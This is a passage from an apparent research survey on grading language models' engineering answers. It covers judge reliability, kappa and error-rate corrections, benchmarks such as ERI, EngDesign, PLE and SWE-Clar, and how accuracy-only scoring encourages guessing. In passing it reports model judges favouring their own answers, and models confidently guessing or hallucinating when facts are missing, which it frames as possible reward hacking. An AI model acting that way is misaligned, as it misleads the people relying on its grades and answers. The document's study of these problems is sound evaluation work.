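Medicine has far more data. OpenAI's HealthBench scores medical conversations against criteria written by physicians, and its developers had physicians check a large sample of the verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of the physicians' judgements, covering 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because they marked 77% of criteria as met, much of their agreement could be due to chance, and a rough calculation gives a kappa of a little under 0.4.

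Physicians disagreed most where information was missing. They split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the medical facts were uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Of the seven groups of criteria, the one about seeking context had the most disagreement, at 30.0%. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Even so, designers of an engineering benchmark should expect experts to disagree most on underspecified problems, and they need to decide in advance which responses deserve credit.

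Model judges do about as well as a single physician on HealthBench, though this is a modest achievement because the physicians often disagree with each other. GPT-4.1's macro F1 against the physicians was 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 0.707 from an independent rerun. *MeditronFO* reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for the physicians on the same measure.

Expert graders also miss errors. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), two groups of human graders agreed on 87% of marks for solution quality, while a model agreed with the more senior group on only 67%. When the human groups disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. The model usually found the errors but marked them more harshly, and it took off marks for skipped steps that the course allowed. In the small study for *Teaching Astronomy with Large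 Language Models*, model graders were also stricter than people, mostly because the people had missed real errors. A grader that takes off marks for anything left unstated is useful for scoring disclosure, but it may also penalize missing assumptions that make no difference to the result.

People can also grade inconsistently from one session to the next. In *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025), two people and two models marked the same exam question twice, three days apart. The people's marks varied more between sessions than the models' did.

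### Where model judges go wrong

Peng and colleagues tested how well 18 models judge single yes/no rubric items on long research reports and coding agents' logs. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met items that the judge passes and the share of unmet items that it fails, so a judge that always answers "yes" scores 50%. On reports, the best model scored 94.7% and human annotators averaged 94.5%. On coding logs, the best model scored 89.4% and human annotators averaged 90.5%. The items were easier than those in many real rubrics because the researchers had removed the ambiguous ones.

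Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of error. The first was accepting partial evidence as meeting the whole item. With the beam rubric, a judge might pass an answer that states whether the load includes its safety factor but then calculates as if the opposite were true. The second was adding requirements that the item didn't contain. A judge might fail "the floor holds the top flange" because the sentence doesn't include the word "assume".

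Judges with similar overall scores made different errors. Among three leading models, the sets of wrong verdicts overlapped by only about 16% on reports and 21% on coding logs. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding logs and lenient on reports, so a judge's strictness can depend on what it is grading.

The choice of judge can change a benchmark score more than switching to a new model would. The HealthBench scores below are all for gpt-oss-120b at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI published the first row. The other two rows come from *MeditronFO* and are both for the same run, which is separate from OpenAI's.

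| Judge | All criteria | General criteria only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 90.1 |

Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a particular conversation and stricter on general ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not make its scores comparable with OpenAI's.

Some judges also favour their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on items that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. For items that an answer had failed, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. On code, most of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 still judged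 97% of the code items correctly, so a ratio of 20 can still mean few errors. On simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly so.

On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more out of 100 than its general level of strictness would predict, and the smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11 more. The two Llama judges were instead less likely to overrate their own answers than other models' answers. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on items that penalise a fault. The beam rubric has one such item, which deducts points for claiming that a fact is missing from the complete version, so a model that judges its own answers might overlook its own false alarms.

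Model judges don't always favor models from their own family. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of responses to cyberattacks, none of the three judges gave its own family noticeably higher scores, and the judges differed mainly in strictness. Their scores agreed closely with a security expert's on a sample of 60 checkpoints, with a weighted kappa of 0.94.

Length is a particular concern here because stating an assumption or showing a check makes an answer longer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) summarises earlier findings that judges comparing two answers tend to prefer the longer one. But a correlation between length and score doesn't prove bias, since the longer answer may have disclosed more. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes a better test, which subtracts the human score from the judge's score for each answer and checks whether the difference grows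 with length. In the paper's worked example, which uses simulated data with a built-in bias, earlier checks of consistency and agreement missed the bias and only this test exposed it.

Even a rubric's layout can affect grading. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), all the judges tested changed some of their scores when researchers reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels but kept their descriptions. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing only the order of the levels changed which answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. This is another reason to prefer yes/no items, which have no levels to number.

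Several simple measures reduce these errors. Peng and colleagues recommend giving the judge one item at a time, because every judge they tested was less accurate on coding logs when it handled four or five at once. Taking the majority of three to five verdicts from the same judge removes some random error, but not the mistakes the judge makes every time. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. The ERI benchmark uses a panel of three judges.

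### Agreement is not validity

Agreement between graders shows that they respond to the same thing, but their scores are valid only if that thing is the behaviour the benchmark is meant to measure. Two programs that search for "assume" or "assumption" will agree on every answer, so their kappa will be 1. Yet both will pass "based on standard assumptions", which names no assumption, and fail "the floor holds the top flange", which states one. Human graders can also agree because they share an error, as when two engineers both forget about buckling.

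*ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (2025) tested ChatGPT as a grader in medical education. Its marks across five sessions were consistent enough to meet the standard for expert graders in high-stakes exams. But its kappa with the human grader was −0.08, slightly worse than chance, and 63% of the answers received marks that were unacceptably far apart. Repeating ChatGPT's marking could not have revealed this disagreement. Agreement was poorest on items that were worded subjectively or needed specialist knowledge. The study had only one human grader, whose marking may explain some of the gap.

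Agreement between different models has the same limit. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, clarifying the most disputed items in a rubric for summaries raised a measure of agreement among five judges by 0.069, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change (−0.007). The two models that sorted missed flaws for Yang and Wang could also have shared a misunderstanding, and no human checked their labels. Even agreement with people can mislead if the people and the models use the same incomplete checklist, as they may have in the modelling-contest study.

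Researchers can test a judge's validity directly by having it grade answers edited so that the correct score is known. For example, they could delete only the sentence about the floor from the good beam answer. The score on the restraint item should then change from yes to no, and the other scores should stay the same. Adding "a qualified engineer should verify this result" shouldn't change any score. A judge that fails such tests isn't measuring disclosure, even if it agrees closely with other judges.

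### Two calculations

Raw agreement is most misleading when a behaviour is rare, as corrective checks often are. Suppose two graders look for corrective checks in 100 answers. Both say yes to 2 answers and both say no to 90. They split on the other 8, with each grader alone in saying yes to 4. They agree on 92% of the answers, which sounds excellent. But each grader said yes 6 times, so chance agreement is

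pₑ = 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887,

and

κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29.

Both graders found a corrective check in only 2 of the 10 answers where either found one. Readers can see this if all four counts are reported, but not from 92% or 0.29 alone.

The other calculation corrects a reported rate for the judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of answers with the behaviour that the judge marks yes, and specificity is the share without it that the judge marks no. If the true rate is π, the judge will report

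reported rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π),

which rearranges to

π = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge reports that 30% of answers contain a useful check, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The true rate is

π = (0.3 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.1 / 0.7 ≈ 14%.

In 1,000 answers, 143 have a useful check. The judge finds 129 of them but also wrongly passes 171 of the 857 answers that have none, so it passes 300 answers in total, more than twice the true number. A judge that sounds fairly accurate can overstate the rate this much because the behaviour is uncommon, which leaves many more chances for a false positive than for a miss.

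The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the specificity were 0.85, the true rate would be 20%, and if it were 0.75, the true rate would be 8%. Error rates can also differ between the models under test. Suppose two models both show useful checks in 14% of answers, but the judge's specificity is 0.8 for the first model, which writes at length, and 0.9 for the second. The judge will report 30% for the first and 21% for the second, and the benchmark will rank the first model higher even though the two are equal. Evaluators therefore need to measure a judge's error rates separately for each model.

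### A protocol for checking a judge

Experts can't re-mark a whole benchmark, but they can mark enough of it to measure the judge's errors. Suppose the judge has said yes to 300 of 1,000 answers and no to 700. Experts rate 100 from each group:

| Judge's verdict | Answers in the benchmark | Answers rated by experts | Behaviour found by experts | Estimated number with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
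| Yes | 300 | 100 | 43 | 129 |
| No | 700 | 100 | 2 | 14 |

The estimated true rate is 143 in 1,000, or 14%. The judge's sensitivity is 129/143, or 90%, and its specificity is 686/857, or 80%. These calculations have to weight each group by its size. Without weights, the 200 rated answers would give a true rate of 22.5% and a specificity of only 63%.

The sample should also cover every model tested and both the complete and incomplete versions of problems, since the judge may err differently on each. It needs many answers that the judge rejected, because these include the cases where the judge missed the behaviour. Finding the behaviour in 2 of 100 rejected answers is compatible with a true share of 0.2% to 7% among all rejected answers, which would mean a sensitivity of 99% to 72% for the judge. Grading 200 answers would take about 40 hours for each behaviour at the 12 minutes per item that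 Peng and colleagues needed.

Two experts should rate each answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model that wrote the answer. They should solve the problem themselves first, or they may overlook an assumption that the answer makes without stating it. A third expert should then settle any disagreements. The benchmark should publish how closely the two original ratings agreed, because the final verdicts don't show how hard the decisions were.

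*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) follows much of this pattern. Its validation sample had three items from each of 53 medical conditions. Three senior physicians rated them without seeing one another's verdicts or the judge's, and a fourth settled disagreements. The judge would pass if it matched the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. The second condition is flawed because a smaller sample widens the interval, which makes passing easier. All the answers in the sample came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the check couldn't show whether the judge treated other models differently.

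Once a judge has passed, its version, prompt and settings should stay fixed, and it should be checked again after any change. Results can change even under the same model name, as when Opus 5 rejected far fewer flawed problems a day after its first runs. Researchers can download an open-weight judge and keep it unchanged. If the judge is only available through an online service, they can have it re-mark the expert-rated sample each time they use the benchmark to see whether its verdicts have changed. The published results should include the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each behaviour and each model, with the underlying counts, so that readers can correct the scores.

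## How the expected behaviour changes with the kind of task

Most of the examples so far have been calculations, in which an assumption is usually a value, a check more arithmetic, and a gap a missing number. Engineers also ask language models for definitions, explanations, comparisons, designs, diagnoses and interpretations of standards. A rubric item such as "states the assumed value" may not apply to those answers, even when they rely on assumptions the reader should be told about.

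### Seven questions about pumps, pipes and beams

The seven task types in this section come from the ERI benchmark by Naser and colleagues. The examples illustrate what a careful engineer would want from a response to each type and are not findings about how models behave.

A definition rests on an assumption about which cases it covers, and a good way to check it is to try it on an awkward case. For example, a model might define the head of a pump as the height to which it can lift water. This is too narrow, because a pump that drives water round a closed heating circuit lifts it no higher overall but still needs head to overcome friction. The question may also be incomplete, because "head" can mean the total or only the height of the lift, and the answer should say which it defines.

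An explanation often assumes a particular physical regime. Suppose someone asks why friction uses up more pressure when the flow in a pipe doubles. In fast, turbulent flow through a rough pipe the loss roughly quadruples, but in slow, orderly (laminar) flow it only doubles. The regime depends on the Reynolds number,

Re = vD/ν,

where v is the speed, D is the bore and ν is the liquid's kinematic viscosity. Flow in a pipe is laminar below about 2,000 and turbulent above about 4,000. At 20 litres a second in a 100 mm pipe, water has a Reynolds number of about 255,000. An oil 500 times as viscous has one of about 510, and its flow is still laminar after the flow doubles. An answer that explains only the quadrupling has silently assumed something like water.

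The beam and immersion heater examples already cover calculations. In a comparison, the assumptions that matter are those that would reverse the ranking if they were wrong. Suppose one pump costs $2,000 and draws 5 kW, and another costs $3,500 and draws 4 kW for the same work. With electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the more expensive pump saves $0.20 an hour and recovers its extra cost after 7,500 hours. That is less than a year of continuous running, but 15 years at 500 hours a year. An answer that recommends either pump without mentioning running hours omits the fact that determines the better choice. If the answer gives the break-even point, readers can compare it with their own running hours.

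In a design task, the missing fact may be a requirement that nobody has settled, such as whether a basement must stay dry if its only drainage pump fails. The final check has to cover every limit on the design, including those that weren't used to choose the design. For example, a pump may be limited in how often it can start. If it removes Q litres a second from a pit that holds V litres between the levels at which the pump starts and stops, the shortest time between starts is 4V/Q seconds. This occurs when water flows in at half the pump's rate. With 10 litres a second and 500 litres between the two levels, the pump could start every 200 seconds, or 18 times an hour. If the manufacturer allows only 12 starts an hour, the pump is unsuitable even though it is powerful enough.

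Fault diagnosis differs most from calculation. Suppose a pump that delivered 20 litres a second last year now delivers 14. The symptom fits at least three causes, and a model that settles on one has made an unstated assumption, even if it is right. The reader has to carry out the useful check, here with a pressure gauge on each side of the pump.

| Possible cause | Pressure at the pump's inlet | Pressure at the pump's outlet |
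|---|---|---|
| The inlet strainer is partly blocked | Lower than before | Lower than before |
| The outlet valve is partly closed | Slightly higher | Higher |
| The impeller, which drives the water, is worn | Slightly higher | Lower |

Almost every diagnosis starts from incomplete information, so a grader should give little credit for saying that more information would help. The grader should instead credit an answer that keeps the possible causes under consideration and names the readings that would distinguish them.

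A standards question may have no answer until the place and date are known. The Hong Kong and French limits on a beam's sag, for example, use different fractions of the span and depend on what the beam carries. If the question doesn't name a country, the model should state which jurisdiction and edition it assumes. Checking the arithmetic can't show that a remembered rule is out of date, so the model should read the current clause or, if it can't open the text, at least identify the clause for someone who can.

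### What ERI counts as success

ERI covers 55 subdomains in nine fields: civil, mechanical, electrical, chemical, environmental, aerospace, materials and industrial engineering, and fire science. Naser and colleagues crossed each subdomain with the seven task types and three levels (undergraduate, graduate and professional), which gives 1,155 combinations. GPT-5 Mini wrote 50 questions with reference answers for each combination, making 57,750 records. The training, validation and test sets in the paper's loading example add up to 53,429 records, presumably because filtering removed the rest.

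The paper's success criteria for the task types fit the pump examples fairly well. An explanation should clarify its assumptions when several regimes could apply, and a comparison should name its criteria. A diagnosis should propose checks that distinguish the possible causes and not assert a single cause when the symptoms don't determine one. A standards answer should acknowledge that it depends on the jurisdiction, edition or context when the question omits them. The diagnosis and standards criteria come close to requiring a model to flag missing information.

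A second table in the paper gives a checklist for each task type at each level, using letters for accuracy, units, choice of method, stated assumptions, verification, clarity, realism and traceability. The letters for stated assumptions and verification appear as follows.

| Task type | Undergraduate | Graduate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Neither | Assumptions | Neither |
| Explanation | Neither | Assumptions | Neither |
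| Calculation | Verification "encouraged" | Assumptions and verification | Verification |
| Comparison | Neither | Assumptions | Neither |
| Design | Assumptions | Assumptions and verification | Verification |
| Troubleshooting | Neither | Assumptions | Neither |
| Code | Neither | Verification | Verification |

Stated assumptions appear in six of the seven graduate rows, one undergraduate row and no professional row. Practice would suggest the reverse, since professional calculations are the ones other people build from. The wording of some professional rows partly makes up for the omission. For example, the calculations row includes "inputs clearly stated; conservative choices justified", and a grader could reward a disclosed assumption under that phrase. But a grader who followed only the letters would give it no credit.

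The checklist includes verification only for calculation, design and code tasks. The professional troubleshooting row lacks the letter for verification, even though its task description includes it. The checklist also has no letter for flagging missing information, which the success criteria include for diagnoses and standards.

"Code" also has two meanings. In the table of success criteria it means building codes and other standards, but in the checklist it means computer programs, with items such as tests, edge cases and logging. The paper's discussion calls these "coding questions" and suggests that small models did badly on them because they had seen little engineering software in training. Its limitations section warns that the same items may refer to superseded material, which fits standards better than programs. A grader who applied the programming checklist to a question about sag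 limits would look for working code and overlook the missing edition of the standard. The scores for this type of question are therefore hard to interpret.

### One mark for the whole answer

Naser and colleagues tested seven models on a sample of about a tenth of the data. Three other models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3, acted as judges. Each judge received the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and gave a mark from 1 (incorrect or irrelevant) to 5 (accurate and well explained). The researchers averaged the three marks. The judges made 115,962 judgements in total, which works out at 5,522 questions per model.

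The rank correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.70 to 0.80, and the two judges in every pair gave marks within one point of each other more than 85% of the time. Agreement within one point is less impressive for the strongest models, whose average marks all lie between 4.3 and 4.5. The judges differed in strictness. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.41 points below the overall mean, and Mistral Small 3 averaged 0.29 above it. Each judge was about equally strict or lenient with all seven models, so the choice of judge did not change their ranking.

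GPT-5 scored highest, at 4.48, then Claude Sonnet 4 at 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 at 4.30. Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, at 2.96. Definitions were the easiest type of task for every model, and design questions were the hardest. On definitions, GPT-5 scored 4.71 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.38. The gap between a model's best and worst types was about 0.55 points for the three leading models and more than 0.93 for the smaller ones. These models are all at least a generation old, so the pattern is more useful than the absolute scores.

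These differences measure how well answers match a reference, not how often models state assumptions, check results or notice gaps. A design answer could have lost marks because it left an assumption unstated, used a poor method or made a sensible choice that differed from the reference. The paper describes a rubric layer that separately scores, among other things, whether assumptions are "stated and bounded" and whether the answer performs or recommends suitable checks, but it reports only the overall mark. Each record in the dataset lists the question, reference answer, field, subdomain, task type and level, but has no entry for any of the three behaviours.

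Models scored lowest on graduate questions, below even the professional ones. Stated assumptions appear mostly in the graduate rows of the checklist, but the judges' marking scale, as the paper describes it, did not include the checklist. The low graduate scores are therefore not evidence that models failed to state assumptions.

In ERI, the questions differ along with the task type, so a difference in scores between task types could come from either. To measure the effect of task type alone, researchers would need to keep the engineering problem the same. They could write one pump problem as a calculation, a comparison and a diagnosis, leave out the same fact each time, and score whether the model flags the missing fact.

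### Can models write the answer key?

A model wrote ERI's questions and reference answers, and other models marked the results. Naser and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is circular and give four replies.

They first reply that the benchmark compares models, so errors in the references affect every model equally and do not change the ranking. This holds only if the models are equally likely to share the errors. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini come from the same developer and may well share habits, including unstated defaults.

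The second reply, that the models that wrote, answered and judged the questions "share no training pipeline", is doubtful because OpenAI made the question writer, one of the judges and the top-ranked model, and the developers of the other two judges each had a model in the test. The ranking was stable across the judges, which gives some reassurance about the judging but not about the references, because all three judges used the same ones.

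The other two replies are empirical. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 all scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the questions, which would be unlikely if many references were wrong. All three scored 3 or below on only 1.7%. The paper treats this as an upper limit on the share of references with invented content, because a strong model would answer correctly, disagree with a faulty reference and lose marks.

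Low scores from strong models were often a sign of a faulty test in an expert audit of six physics benchmarks. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports that faulty grading, incorrect reference solutions, and ambiguous or underspecified questions accounted for most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong. After the experts corrected references and repaired or excluded bad questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's average over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another.

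But the method can't detect errors that the strong models share with the reference, and unstated assumptions are likely to be such errors. If the reference for the beam question assumed the load was already factored without saying so, and all three leading models did the same, their high marks would count as evidence that the reference was sound. More than 1.7% of the questions may therefore lack a needed fact.

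Naser and colleagues acknowledge that generated prompts can over-represent "clean" problem statements. They plan to have experts check a sample of the references against engineering codes and standards. They also plan a second version of ERI with a small human-verified subset, problems with several interacting constraints, and deliberately underspecified prompts where the safe response is to ask a question or refuse to over-specify. That version would test whether models flag incomplete problems much more directly than the current one.

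### Scoring designs by simulation

Models also score low on design in benchmarks that test whether a design works. *Toward Engineering AGI*, a 2025 conference paper by Guo, Li and colleagues, introduced EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 design tasks. The tasks range from structures and robots to circuits and operating systems, so only some concern physical engineering. A program runs each design through a simulation or another set of tests. The best of the 12 models, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.38% of the time.

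The researchers sorted the errors in failed designs from three models, allowing several labels for each failure.

| Type of error | Share of labels across the three models |
|---|---|
| Missing engineering knowledge | 31–33% |
| Breaking a limit stated in the task | 25–36% |
| Applying a textbook solution without adapting it | 11–19% |
| Inventing facts, equations or parameters | 12–13% |
| Miscalculating | 6–9% |

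Checking the arithmetic would have caught few of these errors. Comparing the finished design with the limits in the task would probably catch more, although testing some limits requires a simulation. The textbook solutions that the model did not adapt to the task resemble unstated assumptions, since the model in effect assumes that the familiar case applies.

Guo and colleagues also let four models revise their designs using the evaluation's scores and logs. On a subset of 71 tasks, o3's pass rate reached almost 60% after ten rounds. This shows that an external check can help, but not that the model could have found the same faults by itself. On the analogue circuit tasks, no designs passed even after ten rounds of feedback.

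EngDesign doesn't measure disclosure. Each response has a part for reasoning and a part for the final design, and the evaluation program reads only the design. A warning in the reasoning that the design works only below 40 °C wouldn't change the score.

The benchmark's tasks are designed to have no gaps in the information they provide. Before accepting a task, the researchers had o4-mini judge whether the prompt contained enough information to solve it. If o4-mini flagged something missing or unclear, they worked with the task's author to fix it. This removed the gaps that would have tested whether a model can flag missing information, an ability the researchers relied on when building the benchmark.

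### Complete engineering jobs

*PLE* (Physical-Engineering's Last Exam), by Han, Zhuang and colleagues at Google (2026), tests models on whole jobs rather than single designs. It has 85 tasks in mechanical, electrical, civil and structural engineering. In each task, a model works as an agent for up to six hours, opening files and running code in a project folder that holds an average of 61 drawings, spreadsheets, reports and other files. The model has to produce the documents that an engineer would issue.

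Practising engineers wrote 44 of the tasks from start to finish. In one, a manager wants a cost estimate checked against the drawings before it goes to a broker. Checking is the task itself, and the rubric gives credit for the result of the check. The corrected subtotal of $1,303,717.70 has a weight of 10, while criteria about presentation have a weight of 1.

For the other 41, engineers wrote the brief, an AI agent built the files and the grader, and engineers reviewed the result. Most of these use the score

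s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′.

Here p is the share of all constraints that the design meets. G is 1 if the design meets every hard (safety or feasibility) constraint and 0 otherwise. O′ measures the design's quality, usually its cost, on a scale from 0 for a basic compliant design to 1 for the best theoretically possible. A design that meets 91% of its constraints but fails a hard one scores 0.36. If it instead fails only documentation constraints and its cost is halfway to the ideal, it scores 0.66. G affects only part of the score, so an unsafe design still gets some credit for the constraints it meets.

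The best combination of model and software, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, averaged 50.6% over all 85 tasks. On the tasks with a design score, the items it delivered met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the items met every hard constraint. Small failure rates on individual constraints can produce a gap this large. If an item had ten hard constraints and a 91% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all ten only 39% of the time. One missed clearance can make a design unusable, so a last check against each hard limit matters more in a design task than in a short calculation. Han and colleagues don't report how often the agents made such a check, and the failures could equally reflect checks done badly.

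In the 41 jointly built tasks in *PLE*, the agent must list the requirements it applied, each with its clause and value, which resembles good practice for a standards answer. The grader compares this list with a reference, which can reveal that the agent used the wrong edition of a standard even if the final design happens to comply. But the list covers rules in the project folder, not assumptions about things the folder doesn't contain.

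Under the rules for building those tasks, difficulty must never come from "vague instructions or hidden grading traps". The folders include superseded drawings and unrelated sheets, so the agent has to decide which document governs. This realistically tests how the agent handles conflicting information, but an agent that reads carefully can always find the right answer. A high score therefore wouldn't show that the agent would stop if a needed survey were missing.

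The 50.6% also cannot be compared with ERI's marks to estimate how much harder complete jobs are. The two benchmarks use different models and scoring methods, and the AI agent that built the 41 tasks kept redesigning them until another agent no longer scored too high. Differences between disciplines are hard to interpret too. The best combination scored 69.9% on civil tasks and 46.6% on structural ones, but all ten structural tasks came from the harder, jointly built group.

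*PhysDesignBench* (2026) takes a similar approach with 26 tasks in physics-based design. Agents can test their designs with engineering software, but their time and number of simulations are limited, so they have to choose which checks are worth running, as an engineer with a deadline would.

### Asking before writing software

None of these design benchmarks includes a client who can supply a missing fact. Some software benchmarks do, but programmers can usually rerun a failed test easily, while an engineer may discover a misunderstanding only after the concrete has set.

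*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases 100 tasks on jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and questions a simulated client, played by a language model that has the full requirements. The same model, in a separate role as supervisor, checks each reply before the agent receives it. Once the agent stops asking questions, it gets no more help.

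The test then continues from the same conversation in two separate runs. In one, the agent writes the software, which must pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. The runs are separate so that the questions don't give the agent hints for writing the software. GPT-6 Astra delivered working software for 67% of the tasks and scored 87.5% on the questions. Claude Opus 5 delivered working software for 63% and scored 84.0%.

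Across nine models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.89. Better questioning may lead to better software, but stronger models may just be better at both. The instructions also told agents to clarify critical details, so the scores don't show whether the agents would have noticed the gaps unprompted.

Missing details clearly hurt performance when the model cannot ask for them. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from reports of real software faults. An agent running a mid-sized open model fixed 43.8% of the faults with the full reports and 23.7% with the incomplete ones. Success was most closely associated with details about the failure itself, such as the error message, followed by details of how to implement the repair, though the margins of error overlapped.

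They also examined which questions a user could answer. The answer to "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" may be useful, but someone reporting a fault is unlikely to know it. Good questions tended to be about things the user could observe. A small model that the researchers trained to ask such questions matched GPT-5's results, with about 37% of faults fixed, but asked an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of clarification. Many coding benchmarks can't measure clarification because they give the agent one request and no chance to reply. *RealSWE* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own design.

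Both ideas would apply to engineering. After an agent has questioned a client about a drainage pump, a separate run could test whether it can state the allowed number of starts per hour and whether the basement must stay dry during a failure. A rubric could also distinguish between asking a building manager for the pump's efficiency at its current flow and asking for the model number on its nameplate. Few managers would know the efficiency, but the agent could use the model number to look it up.

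## How scoring and training change the behaviour

A benchmark that marks only the final answer gives a model no credit for reporting that a fact is missing. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model and use similar scores as rewards in training, so a scoring rule that favours guessing can produce models that guess instead of reporting missing facts.

### When answering pays

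Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

points. This is better than declining when

p > k/(1 + k).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, answering raises a model's expected score even when its chance of being right is one in a hundred. With a penalty of 1 point, it does so only if that chance is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3 points, only if it is above 75%.

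In an incomplete engineering problem, most of the uncertainty may come from the missing fact rather than the calculation. Suppose a model's guess on the pump question that omits the efficiency has a 40% chance of matching the answer key. If a correct answer earns 1 point, guessing gains 0.4 points on average when wrong answers carry no penalty, but loses 1.4 points on average when they carry a 3-point penalty.

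A benchmark can also reward flagging directly, but this has little effect if few problems contain anything to flag. If 5% of the problems are flawed and wrong answers carry no penalty, never flagging loses a model at most 5% of the marks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 problems are flawed, and two models each solve 90% of the valid problems they attempt. One never flags anything and scores 855. The other flags all 50 flawed problems but also rejects 6% of the valid ones, and it scores 854. A developer who looked only at the totals would have no reason to prefer the second model. If the flaws are accidental and the answer key gives a number for each flawed problem, flagging earns no marks.

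### Accuracy scores and guessing

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech apply this argument to hallucinations, which are confident, plausible falsehoods. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even there "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

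They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows below show the results of applying penalties to their published percentages.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

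On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower before because it declined more often, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. They tested this by having four leading models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers conflicted. With no stated rule, this precaution lowered accuracy for all four models, and GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%. With a stated penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and it helped every model at every penalty tested. But stating the rule did not by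 itself make the models cautious enough. Without the precaution, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the answer will be used. The paper points out that a wrong capacity limit for a lift is more serious than a wrong guess at an acronym. It also acknowledges that its scoring is simplified, because it recognises only right, wrong and declined answers. An answer such as "The motor must supply 2.94/η kW", which leaves the efficiency η unspecified, fits none of these categories. The threshold therefore suits a status field, but scoring a stated assumption still requires a rubric.

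### Objections to the incentive account

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) respond to an earlier version of the argument. They argue that hallucination comes from the design of language models, which must always continue the text and have no internal record of what they know. On this view, better scoring changes only the style of the output, and the remedy is an external program that checks claims against a store of facts and blocks unsupported ones.

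The evidence doesn't fit the strong form of this claim. GPT-6-Astra rejected all 30 of Yang and Wang's impossible mechanics problems and none of the matching valid ones. Ackermann and Emanuilov describe declining as just another learned pattern of text, but engineers need a model that declines flawed problems but not valid ones, even if that behaviour is a learned pattern. Their remedy is still sensible where a program can calculate the limit that a design must not exceed.

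A narrower objection is that a wrong answer may come from ignorance or from a habit of guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment. Opus 5's results come closer to separating them. The model recognised every impossible beam and disk when asked only whether the design could work, but accepted about half of them in full answers. But nobody has shown that accuracy scoring caused the habit of guessing.

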